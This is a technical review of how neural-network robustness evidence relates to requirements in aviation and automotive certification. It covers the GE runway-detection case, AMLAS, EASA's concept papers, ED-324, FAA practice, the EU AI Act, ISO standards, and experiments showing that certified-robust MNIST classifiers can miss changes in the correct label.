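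Three cameras, on the nose and on each wing, feed three perception units. Each unit contains a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading angle, and a filter meant to stop pictures unlike the training data from reaching the network. The flight management system combines the three pairs of estimates and sends commands to the autopilot. The network is an existing research model and is very small. Its creators reduced each input picture to 8 by 16 grey values so that they could analyse the network with the Marabou verifier. They trained it on 179,327 simulated pictures of a single runway.

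The argument uses the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative route to approval for software that existing standards do not suit. NASA credits a working group, active from 2015 to 2019, with creating and refining them. A product must have all three:

- *Intent*: the defined intended behaviour (in practice, the requirements) is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders want.
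- *Correctness*: the implementation is correct with respect to those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
- *Innocuity*: any part of the implementation that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable impact.

For each property, Paul and colleagues list premises that together justify the claim. They leave the evidence, and the choice of how to produce it, to whoever builds an actual system. They therefore test what the argument would need and report no robustness results for the network.

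Intent corresponds mainly to premise 1. The example requirement is that the network shall compute the angle between the aircraft's centreline and the runway's during approach and landing, when it receives a filtered image. It gives no permitted error, so it does not yet define which outputs are acceptable for a given input. A tester could not say whether an estimate of 2.3 degrees passes when the true angle is 2.0, and the argument for Correctness has no definite claim to establish. The requirement also omits the network's other output, the distance from the centreline. Paul and colleagues offer their requirements as illustrations and expect the stakeholders to agree on error tolerances and operating conditions.

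Correctness covers premises 2, 5 and 6. The developer must check the requirements on separate qualification data that represents the foreseeable operating conditions, first on the trained network and then on the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware or a suitable stand-in. The reported test results do not provide enough evidence for premise 2. The network's mean squared error over both outputs is between 2.7 and 3.7 for morning, afternoon and overcast pictures, and 15.7 for night pictures. This combined average does not show whether the angle on any one picture was within tolerance.

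### How robustness enters the GE argument

Robustness appears in the safety assessment rather than the functional requirement. Paul and colleagues list "ANN robustness failure" as a failure condition of the artificial neural network (ANN). They describe it as a response to common environmental noise that the training data did not include. Their example is a system that misclassifies pictures after slight noise, tilting or stretching. For the runway network, the result would be wrong steering data. The definition refers to *incorrect* outputs, which can only be judged against the required answer, so it is broader than a failure of premise 4.

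To counter this failure, they add a requirement that the training data include artificially altered examples covering "all known non-adversarial input parameter variations" that can affect the output in foreseeable conditions. This requirement exists because of a hazard, and in DO-178C terms it is derived, meaning it does not trace directly to a higher-level requirement.

A reviewer can check whether the training data contains blurred or tilted pictures, but their presence does not show that the trained network handles such pictures correctly. Meeting the data requirement is therefore a reason to expect premise 4 to hold, though the network's behaviour still needs testing. The data requirement also relies on premise 3, because every altered training picture needs a label and developers often copy the label from the original.

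The word "non-adversarial" narrows the claim further. Premise 4 covers every member of a perturbation set, so supporting it takes a proof or at least a deliberate search for the worst member, and the data requirement includes neither. One argument for the restriction is that, according to Gariel and colleagues, an attacker cannot systematically alter large parts of an airspace scene. But a runway is a smaller and more accessible target than the sky, and they also cite an experiment in which researchers fooled a network by physically altering a stop sign. The word "known" also excludes any variation that the developers did not think of.

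### Downstream requirements for what remains

Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a neural network, because nobody can point to the parts of it that the requirements do not call for. Paul and colleagues argue by contradiction instead of searching for such parts. The developer identifies every failure condition of the component and shows that some requirement mitigates each one. If that succeeds, no part of the network can have an unacceptable impact. The argument's weak point is that the list of failure conditions must be complete, which they concede in a footnote is hard to prove mathematically.

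The argument has changed since GE first proposed it. *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a level D battery monitor for a flight recorder's backup power supply. The component's own requirements had to mitigate all its failures. As in DO-178C, robustness testing supported only the premise that the component handles off-nominal inputs correctly, and other tests supported the claim that it meets its requirements.

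The earlier approach was no longer enough at level A, because a network can give a wrong answer on an ordinary picture it has never encountered, and nothing inside the component can detect the error. The 2026 version therefore lets requirements on downstream equipment mitigate some failures. In the runway system, the flight management system must announce a failure when the steering data from all three units disagree for 10 consecutive cycles.

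Under this rule, an occasional wrong estimate in one unit is tolerable if the rest of the system catches it, so premises 2 and 4 can have exceptions, but the argument depends more on premise 7. The rule does not specify how large a difference counts as disagreement, and it detects only errors that differ between the units. Paul and colleagues call the redundancy a simple notional example and assume that other engineers will verify the downstream requirement separately, under existing standards or the Overarching Properties.

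### AMLAS: robustness as a requirement

The guidance by Hawkins and colleagues describes AMLAS, a process developed at the University of York for use in several industries. It produces a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The process has six stages, covering scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each has a template for its part of the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system, reports that the process yields 34 pieces of safety evidence.

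Under AMLAS, a network's safety requirements must always cover both performance and robustness. One of its example performance requirements is that the network detect any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Its example robustness requirements are that the network perform as required across the defined range of lighting and identify a person whatever their pose. These are requirements in the ordinary sense, since they specify what the network must get right.

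Both kinds of requirement matter because either can be too weak alone. Another example in the guidance requires every bounding box (the rectangle a detector draws around an object) to be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. A detector that draws no boxes satisfies this requirement but fails the accuracy requirement.

The guidance introduces local robustness later, as one possible kind of evidence. The developer must carry out at least one verification activity for every safety requirement, by testing or mathematical proof. A proof needs a formal property, and the developer must justify in writing that this property adequately represents the intent of the requirement. Hawkins and colleagues are sceptical about the usual choice, local robustness. For images, they write, knowing that a network is robust around one sample when pixel values change by less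 than 0.06 is little help in judging its robustness in rain.

In this written justification, a developer would have to defend both premise 3 and the step from pixel changes to real conditions. AMLAS makes it clear that both need defending but doesn't provide a method for doing so.

### Which premises each argument supports

| Premise | GE runway case (Paul and colleagues) | AMLAS (Hawkins and colleagues) |
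|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirement relates inputs to acceptable outputs | Demanded under Intent; the example has no error tolerance | Supported by turning system requirements into measurable ones, then validating them by review or simulation |
| 2. Reference outputs acceptable | Supported by tests on qualification data | Supported by tests on independent verification data |
| 3. Required answer constant | Assumed wherever altered pictures keep their labels | Assumed, unless the developer's written justification covers it |
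| 4. Network's output constant | Made more likely by the training data; not shown | Supported if the developer chooses a suitable test or proof |
| 5. Sets cover or sample the domain | Demanded; how to test it is an open question | Demanded, with a written justification of the test data |
| 6. Analysed network matches installed one | Supported by a second check on the target hardware or a stand-in | Supported by integration tests; the match between formal model and network is a claim left undeveloped |
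| 7. Component requirement is enough for the system | Supported in part by the hazard assessment and downstream requirements | Assumes that the system engineers allocated the right requirements; scenario tests give some support |

"Supported" here means that the argument requires a suitable kind of evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on the actual system. For premise 5, Paul and colleagues list two problems as unsolved. One is how to test efficiently whether data represents a complex domain. The other is how to assign a failure probability to a network, as engineers do for a conventional sensor. Gariel and colleagues state the premise as a goal: acceptable performance on the certification data should imply acceptable performance in the operational domain.

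Robustness is not sufficient in either argument. In their NASA memorandum, Agogino and colleagues likewise count it as one of the model properties that contribute to assurance, and they also require a validated account of the intended function.

Premise 7 depends on details that a component's accuracy score may not measure. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a car on a motorway whose network recognises a road sign correctly but places it in the wrong position. The sign applies only to traffic leaving at the junction, so the car could cause an accident by braking on the main carriageway, even if the network's label for the sign is stable and correct.

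Robustness can even weaken the protection provided by the rest of the system. In one AMLAS example, a pedestrian detector has to be right on 80% of frames, and the car uses the majority result over a series of consecutive frames. If errors in different frames were independent, the majority result over five frames would be right about 94% of the time. But consecutive frames are often almost identical, so a locally robust network that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next four, making the majority result wrong too. The three runway units have a similar weakness. If their networks were trained on the same images and make the same stable mistake, their outputs agree and the flight management system announces nothing.

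## What regulators and standards ask robustness evidence to show

A company seeking approval for a neural network must meet a list of objectives or duties, and nearly every such list includes robustness. The meaning of robustness varies from list to list, as does how closely it is tied to requirements. None of the finished lists sets a number that a network must reach.

### EASA's concept paper

In March 2024 EASA published Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning. It applies to AI that assists a person (Level 1) or works in a team with one (Level 2). The paper is not a regulation, but EASA can apply its "first set of usable objectives" to individual certification projects until formal rules exist. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept no learned components at criticality levels A or B, the two highest.

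These are the main objectives for the trained network that concern robustness or requirements ("applicant" means the company seeking approval):

| Objective | What the applicant should do | EASA's notes |
|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | Set requirements for training, including robustness and stability metrics and their acceptable levels | For stability, the size of the perturbations should represent the operating domain |
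| LM-10 | Verify the trained network against its requirements | An analysis should confirm that test cases cover every requirement |
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm | Replaced training examples, noise, wrong labels |
| LM-12 | Verify the stability of the trained network over the whole operating domain | Fluctuating inputs, such as sensor noise |
| LM-13 | Verify the robustness of the trained network in adverse conditions | Snow or fog, inputs from outside the domain, adversarial cases |

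"Stability" has two meanings in this list. For LM-11, the applicant changes the training data and looks at how much the resulting network differs. For LM-12, the applicant keeps the trained network fixed and changes its inputs.

LM-12 comes closest to premise 4, that the output stays the same throughout each perturbation set. It requires the applicant to cover the whole operating domain, from ordinary cases to extreme ones, while a local robustness result concerns a single reference input. But it is less demanding about the perturbations themselves. EASA's note mentions anticipated perturbations such as sensor noise and does not call for the worst case in each set, so tests with realistic noise might be enough.

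LM-13 is closer to DO-178C's sense of robustness. A picture of a runway in fog has a required answer, and a test shows whether the network gives it. The adversarial cases are unusual because, as EASA describes them, they are "not based on the requirements". A tester finds them by searching for inputs that disrupt the network's expected behaviour, but still needs a requirement, or something like one, to know what behaviour to expect.

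EASA expects test cases as evidence for LM-13. It calls formal methods (mathematical proof) promising, but says that for now they appear to be "limited to local evaluations". It also suggests using optimisation tools that imitate an attacker to find inputs that fool the network. The applicant would add these inputs to the data and retrain. This may well improve the network, but once it has been trained on those inputs, they no longer give independent evidence about it. EASA warns in the same paper that going back to an earlier step can invalidate the test set.

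The applicant repeats much of this after converting the network to run on the aircraft's hardware, checking stability under IMP-09, robustness under IMP-10 and requirements under IMP-11. These checks help support premise 6, that the installed network behaves like the analysed one. For IMP-11, EASA wants the component tested on its target hardware and then inside its subsystem, with representative connections to the sensors. EASA recommends requirements-based testing for the trained network and calls it "necessary" for the installed one.

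LM-16 is a final check that the verification of the trained network is complete. It includes correct test procedures, coverage of every requirement, stability over the whole operating domain, and performance on "all pairs" of operating-domain parameters. Suppose an applicant describes the domain by five kinds of runway, four kinds of weather and three kinds of light. Of the 60 possible combinations, 20 well-chosen ones are enough to include every pair, such as fog with dusk. The rule doesn't specify how many pictures each pair needs. Testing only those 20 combinations can also miss a failure that occurs only when three particular conditions are present together, because the other 40 stay untested.

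### Who sets the level in Issue 02

EASA requires the applicant to define and document acceptable levels for robustness and stability, because these "generally depend on the use case". For a runway detector, an applicant might propose that realistic camera noise can change the answer on at most one test picture in 1,000 (an invented figure). EASA has no figure of its own to compare with the proposal, but it could question whether the noise matches the real camera and whether the aircraft can tolerate that many changed answers.

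A robustness test can count as requirements-based verification, because the robustness levels set under LM-02 are themselves requirements and LM-10 calls for verification against them. But robustness tests can't be all of that verification, because LM-10 also covers the requirements that the system's designers allocated to the component, such as reporting a runway when one is in view.

The same evidence can serve more than one objective. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes a "safety net" whose entries are points at which the developer has verified the network's output against the formal specification. The paper offers these entries as evidence for LM-10. It also treats evidence of stability as a by-product of building the net, so no separate stability tests are needed. Using the same points for both objectives is reasonable because the developer compares the output with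 the required answer at each one. If the developer had recorded only whether the output stayed the same, the points could not serve as evidence for LM-10.

### Proposed Issue 03 and NPA 2025-07

EASA has published two proposals since Issue 02. The earlier one, published on 10 November 2025, is Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a consultation on changes to EASA's rules. EASA says it sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the notice covers Levels 1 and 2, and that a second notice, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to each aviation domain. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists technical robustness as one part of that framework, alongside explainability, risk mitigation and human oversight.

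EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. It adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which can operate with no person present. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post by mefby on the proposal's opening chapters, reports that EASA concedes that nobody can exhaustively verify a learned system and uses the declared operating domain as a "proxy" for the missing traceability. If so, much more depends on premise 5, that the evidence covers or properly samples this domain.

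Neither proposal appears to have changed how robustness relates to requirements. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists requirements definition, verification and validation, and robustness testing as separate parts of AI assurance. It suggests that authorities ask how an applicant has verified that a model both performs its intended function at an appropriate level and has "generalisation and robustness properties".

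### ED-324/ARP6983, the planned industry standard

DO-178C became the normal route to approval because European and American regulators accepted a standard that industry had helped to write. EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, want their joint document on machine learning to gain the same acceptance. It is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

SAE International and EUROCAE have not published ARP6983 / ED-324. In October 2026 the web page of EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of the working group, still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, had given an earlier target of June 2026. At the time of the presentation, the group was working through about 1,800 comments from a first SAE ballot. EUROCAE now doesn't expect to publish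 supporting information and worked use cases until mid-2027.

According to the presentation, the first issue will cover only networks that learn by supervised training and stay fixed afterwards, and developers cannot use it if the hazard assessment gives a level above C. It would therefore not cover the GE runway system, which is at level A. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the group has not agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B.

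The draft follows the same general plan as EASA's paper. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the developer verifies that the data, the data processing and the trained model meet their specified requirements. After integrating the model into the wider system or software, the developer must also check that the installed model matches the trained one, because tests of individual items cannot show this. The working group's presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That is true only if the thresholds came from a sound assessment of how each error would affect the aircraft, which the draft leaves to the established system-level process.

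Robustness can enter this process as a requirement with a measurable limit. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) aims to comply with ED-324 and pays particular attention to specifying robustness and stability requirements for a function that estimates a helicopter's weight. The developers set thresholds on machine-learning metrics and verify them with confidence intervals. They calculate the intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling the test results many times and recalculating the metric on each sample. A network whose average error is just below the limit might therefore fail if the interval extends above the limit.

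The same paper also uses interval bound propagation, which takes a range for each input and calculates a range certain to contain the output of every layer. Researchers normally use this method to train networks against adversarial examples or to prove robustness. The helicopter project uses it to check whether the values in the intermediate layers stay within set limits. The mathematics is the same, but the limits come from the requirements instead of the network's own output on a reference input.

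### What the FAA expects

The FAA has no equivalent of the concept paper and works from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it is concerned about ED-324's emphasis on the development process at the expense of evaluating the finished product. It has described six characteristics of a trained model and expects applicants to write requirements on them, then show that the deployed system meets those requirements:

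- precision, or how closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data;
- behaviour, both inside and outside the operating domain;
- expected error in use;
- the level of confidence in the output, as a statistical measure;
- sensitivity, meaning the change in the output when the input changes;
- completeness of the data over the valid inputs.

Sensitivity is the closest of these to machine-learning robustness. It is a quantity to specify, and lower values are not presumed to be better. An applicant could set both an upper and a lower limit, and the lower limit would rule out a distance estimator whose output never changes.

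In the first worked example, Collins Aerospace built a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It deliberately chose a function at level D, a low assurance level. Its submission to the FAA described the network and its operating domain, the training data and procedure, and test results showing that the network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability. The FAA agreed on a method of compliance in an issue paper, a document that settles a novel question for a particular project. The agreement did not reduce the assurance required of the network, even though the network was one small part of a larger program.

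### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, which applies across industries, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. For robustness, the system must be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies that may occur within the system or the environment". The Act covers deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples, under cybersecurity.

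The article allows a company to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan. This duty is quite unlike local robustness, because a system could satisfy it with a fragile network if a second channel reliably caught the errors. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act regulates whole systems, while machine-learning research mostly studies models. They also find that the Act doesn't explain what role accuracy plays in measuring robustness, or what "consistent" performance means.

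The EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act counts both accidental and deliberate causes as cyber threats, whereas the AI Act places accidental causes under robustness. A certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can still serve as proof of compliance with the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the two definitions conflict, so a company may be unsure whether a test result supports the robustness requirement or the cybersecurity one.

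The EU AI Act does not specify how robust a system must be or how to test it. Article 9 requires the company to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose, so the company chooses the thresholds before it tests. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the required levels of robustness and the test methods. If the European Commission accepts a standard, systems that comply with it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

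Those standards are late. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by 30 April 2025, with robustness as one of the subjects. In November 2025 the Commission gave the lack of standards as a reason for proposing to postpone the high-risk duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The law moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys.

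Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft and cars. Instead, the Act requires the Commission to take its high-risk requirements into account when writing rules under the existing aviation and vehicle laws. Article 108 sets this duty for aviation, and EASA responded with NPA 2025-07. Aircraft manufacturers will therefore face Article 15's requirements in the form EASA gives them.

### ISO/IEC 24029: methods for assessing robustness

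The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a voluntary series on how to assess the robustness of neural networks. It does not cover whether a network is fit for a particular purpose.

Part 1, a 2021 technical report, surveys the available methods and divides them into statistical, formal and empirical ones. Its workflow starts with a statement of the robustness goals, which the report's user chooses, and ends with a decision on whether the network has met them.

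Part 2, a full standard from 2023, explains how to choose and apply formal methods. It distinguishes several kinds of property:

- *stability*, the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change;
- *sensitivity*, the extent to which the output varies when they change;
- *relevance*, how much influence each input has on the output;
- *reachability*, whether an agent that the network controls can get into a given set of states.

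Stability and sensitivity compare the network's outputs on different inputs with each other, as local and standard robustness do. Reachability can express an actual safety requirement, for example that a taxiing aircraft never leaves the taxiway, but proving this requires a mathematical model of how the aircraft moves.

ISO defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under any circumstances", and performance normally depends on correct answers. A developer who cites a stability proof under Part 2 as evidence of robustness in this sense therefore still has to establish premises 2 and 3, which concern the required answers.

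Part 3, which ISO last listed as a draft, will cover statistical methods. These can help estimate how often a network fails in an operating domain, while the proofs in Part 2 apply to bounded sets of inputs.

### ISO/PAS 8800: road vehicles

Carmakers work with two older safety standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but whose design is not good enough for the situation, as when a network misses a pedestrian in unusual clothing. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts and extends both for AI. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

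Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developer derives requirements for the AI system from the vehicle's safety requirements, considering properties such as robustness and generalisation. The developer then verifies the requirements and makes an assurance argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose the vehicle must not hit a pedestrian who steps out 30 metres ahead. The developer might derive a required detection rate at that distance, then require the network to maintain it in rain and at dusk. The rain and dusk requirements are robustness requirements of the kind in AMLAS, where each case has a right answer.

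The specification gives no general threshold for robustness. Its structure allows a network to fail on some inputs if the developer can show that the vehicle handles the failure safely, perhaps because radar detects a pedestrian the network misses. A failed local robustness check would then need to be assessed, but it would not automatically affect approval.

### Does any text treat robustness as sufficient?

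| Text and status in October 2026 | Relation to requirements | Evidence | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 (guidance) | Separate objectives, side by side | Tests; formal methods where they work | The applicant |
| EASA Proposed Issue 03 and NPA 2025-07 (proposals) | Robustness is one part of assurance | Includes robustness testing and requirements-based work | Not settled until EASA adopts final texts |
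| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | Robustness can be one of the requirements | Verification of data, model and installed component | The developer, from system requirements |
| FAA (case by case) | Requirements on six characteristics, including sensitivity | Evidence about the deployed system | The applicant, in agreement with the FAA |
| AI Act, Article 15 (law, duties postponed) | Robustness stands beside accuracy and cybersecurity | Testing; harmonised standards once accepted | The company, before it tests |
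| ISO/IEC 24029 (Parts 1 and 2 published) | Covers robustness only | Statistical, formal and empirical methods | The user of the standard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (published) | Robustness helps to shape the safety requirements | Verification and an assurance argument | The developer |

The network that answers "clear" for every picture of a taxiway is a useful test of the claim. Its output never changes, so an applicant could present excellent stability results for it under EASA's LM-12. But it would fail LM-10, because it would miss every vehicle in the test pictures. On the measures the FAA lists, it would have zero sensitivity and would fail on precision. It would also lack the appropriate level of accuracy that the AI Act requires, and an equivalent detector in a car would not meet its required detection rate under ISO/PAS 8800.

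Only ISO/IEC 24029 offers criteria that the network could pass outright, including stability under Part 2. A company could truthfully report that it had followed the standard and proved the network stable. But if it applied to EASA with only that report, it would have evidence for LM-12 and perhaps part of LM-13, and none for LM-10.

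## Whether the required answer stays the same under the perturbation

A robustness check starts from an image with a known correct answer and uses that answer for every altered version. For example, the definition of certification in *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) includes a correct label only for the unaltered image. Premise 3 extends that label to every other image in the set. A verifier cannot check this premise because its input contains the network and the set, but no independent information about the correct answers.

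Researchers assume that the required answer stays the same because nobody can write down the right answer for every possible picture. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample specification that allows every input value in a dataset to change by up to 0.01 and requires a fixed class for all the resulting inputs. This illustration gives no reason for choosing 0.01, but a real specification would need one.

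Someone also has to decide the required answer for an altered picture. Suppose haze thickens in front of a vehicle on the taxiway. The vehicle is still there, so judged by the actual scene, the answer is "blocked" at every density. A person who has only the picture would say "blocked" until the vehicle fades from view, and after that could not tell. The requirement's owners have to choose between these two standards or ask for a third answer, such as "image unusable". When a program has altered the pixels arbitrarily, there is no real scene behind the picture, so the only available standard is what a person would judge it to show.

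### Digits that people read differently

Five researchers tested premise 3 by asking people to label pictures from inside the perturbation sets. They published the work twice, first as Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, and then in a longer version as Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They were looking for what they call invariance-based adversarial examples, altered inputs *x* for which

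*N*(*x*) = *N*(*x*₀), but *y*(*x*) ≠ *y*(*x*₀).

In an ordinary adversarial example the network's answer changes when it should not. Here it stays the same when it should change.

They used MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which networks could resist large perturbations. For each picture, their program took training pictures of other digits, rotated, shifted and resized them slightly, and picked the closest match. It then changed the original to resemble that match as closely as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 pictures by hand, in an editor that kept the changes within the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

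| Limit on the alteration | Success, by program | Success, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel changes by at most 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Each pixel changes by at most 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| Any change to a few pixels (26 on average) | 55% | not reported |

The labellers agreed unanimously on 98 of 100 untouched digits, so they were not careless. Two of the success rates are less certain. For the last row, Tramèr and colleagues count 55 pictures with a new digit, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement, which makes 107 when there were only 100 pictures. The text of the 2019 paper gives 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100, and 14 instead of 21 for the 0.3 limit. The lower figures are probably correct for the 70% rule.

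The most important test used a network that other researchers had certified. They had proved that, for 87% of the test pictures, the network gives the labelled digit under every alteration of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 pictures the program had altered within this limit, the network gave the original digit for 96% but agreed with the human labellers on only 63%. On the 50 handmade pictures, it agreed with them on 12%. Tramèr and colleagues found no error in the proof. The network did what the proof guaranteed, and it was wrong because the required digit had changed.

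They also claim that training for robustness makes this problem worse. On the successful alterations at 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network trained to resist such changes never did. This comparison is weak because it involves only about 20 pictures and the ordinary network in the 2019 paper also scored zero. Better evidence is that agreement with people fell across a series of networks they trained to resist larger and larger changes, up to 0.4.

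### When the perturbation set is too large

Let *ε*\*(*x*₀) be the distance from a reference input *x*₀ to the nearest input with a different required answer. If the radius of the perturbation set is larger than *ε*\*(*x*₀), premise 3 is false and a robust network must break the requirement somewhere in the set, as with the rule about alerting at 500 m. For a picture, however, nobody knows *ε*\* in advance.

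The required answer cannot stay the same under every perturbation when the radius is large enough. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and every pixel may change by 0.5, any picture can become the same uniform mid-grey. That grey picture is then in the perturbation set of every reference input, so a network that was robust at all of them would have to give them all the same answer. The MNIST experiments used a limit of 0.4, which is not far below 0.5.

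Reducing the radius until it excludes every alteration that changes the required answer also excludes many harmless alterations, because they lie further away than the nearest harmful one. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A network's answer should change for the pineapple but not for the noise, and no single L2 radius can express both requirements. The researchers also prove that it is as hard to build a distance measure that always puts pictures with the same required answer closer together than pictures with different ones as it is to build a perfect classifier. With such a measure, a program could label any picture correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

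Small objects make the safe radius smaller. In an invented example, a vehicle fills 15 by 15 pixels and differs in brightness from the taxiway by 0.3. Painting it out changes the picture by 0.3 in L-infinity distance and by 4.5 in L2 distance. If haze reduces the contrast to 0.05, those distances fall to 0.05 and 0.75. The safe radius is therefore smallest in bad weather, when robustness matters most, and a single radius for the whole test set will be too large for some pictures or needlessly small for others. To check a proposed radius, an engineer can paint the vehicle out of each "blocked" picture, measure the distance, and reject any radius that is not smaller than that distance. A radius that passes this check may still be unsafe, because a smaller alteration might also hide the vehicle.

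The certified digit network scores well on unaltered digits, so ordinary test scores do not reveal the fault. Tramèr and colleagues explain that this is possible because MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the dataset may never include the in-between pictures where the required answer changes. A network can then rely on features that predict the label well within the dataset but do not define the digit. Jacobsen and colleagues give the simple example of a classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the picture. Rounding removes most small changes, so the classifier is very robust. But pictures that people read as a 1 and a 4 can become identical after rounding, and the classifier must then give both the same answer. To find this kind of fault, somebody has to look at the altered pictures and relabel them.

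### When the perturbation set is too small

With a small enough radius, premise 3 is rarely in doubt, but the result covers very little. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) measured the L-infinity distance between every two MNIST pictures of the same digit. For every digit, even the closest two were much farther apart than 0.05, the largest radius that the 2021 edition of the annual verification competition used for MNIST. So even if a verifier proved the network right within that radius of every training picture, the proofs would cover none of the test pictures. Larger radii do not solve this, because adversarial examples lie closer to the training pictures than new digits do.

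Geng and colleagues call the usual approach "data as specification" and propose instead to describe each class by which of the network's units are active, meaning their output is above zero. They ran all the training pictures of one digit through the network and kept the units that were active on at least 99% of them, or inactive on at least 99%. This list of units and their states is the digit's activation pattern. They then used the Marabou verifier to try to prove that the network outputs that digit for every input that produces the pattern, however far the input is from any training picture.

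For the digit 1 the proof succeeded, and 959 of the 1,135 test pictures of a 1, or 84%, followed the pattern. This was the highest share for any of the ten digits, though the paper's abstract gives it as the share of MNIST data covered. For the other digits, the share was between 71% and 82%. The results depend heavily on which units the pattern includes. If it includes only the units that behaved the same way on every training picture of a 1, it covers 99% of the test pictures, but the property no longer holds. If it includes all units that behaved the same way on 95% of those training pictures, it covers only 40% of the test pictures.

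They also combined patterns with ordinary perturbation sets, so the proof covered only images that were within a given distance of an input and followed the pattern. They tested inputs for which the competition had already found adversarial examples. On MNIST, the combined property held for six of seven such inputs at a radius of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it held for three of seven at 0.12, against one particular wrong class. The known adversarial examples still exist within those radii, so the networks are not robust there. The combined property holds because those examples do not follow the pattern.

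Activation patterns have a more basic weakness as specifications, which is that they come from the network itself, while a requirement must define the right answer independently of the network. The proof therefore shows that inputs which affect the network the way 1s usually do get the answer 1, but not that they are 1s. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), which develops the method further, claims that inputs covered by a verified pattern provably belong to the class. This claim is too strong, because Geng and colleagues themselves show a test picture labelled 7 that follows the verified pattern for 1. They blame the labels, saying that such pictures look alike to people too. They may be right, but only a person could settle that.

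Patterns are also specific to one set of weights. Retraining changes the units' roles, so the developer must then extract and verify new patterns. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) instead derives specifications from conventional algorithms that do the same job as the network. According to the paper, the advantages are that these specifications can apply to other networks and that engineers can check them against what they know of the task. A reviewer cannot check a pattern such as "unit 41 active, unit 97 inactive" in that way.

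### Deriving the set from operating conditions

A more promising approach begins with a condition that the requirement mentions, such as haze, and works out which pictures that condition can produce. For haze, the standard physical formula is the Koschmieder model. Light from an object at distance *d* reaches the camera weakened by the factor

*t* = e^(−*βd*),

where *β* measures the density of the haze, and the missing share, 1 − *t*, is replaced by the brightness of the haze itself.

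Suppose a runway detector must work when visibility is 600 m or more. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which *t* falls to 0.05, which gives *β* = 3 ÷ 600 = 0.005 per metre. The perturbation set is then every picture with *β* between 0 and 0.005, and the upper limit comes from the requirement. For runway markings 300 m away, *t* is 0.22 in the thickest permitted haze. If the haze has a brightness of 0.8, the brightness of the asphalt rises from 0.2 to about 0.67 and that of the markings falls from 0.9 to 0.82. The markings are still visible, so "runway" is still a reasonable required answer.

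An L-infinity set would need a radius of about 0.47 to include this picture. A set that large would also include a picture in which the asphalt and markings are the same grey (0.55). Premise 3 is therefore plausible for the haze set but false for the distance-based set that contains it.

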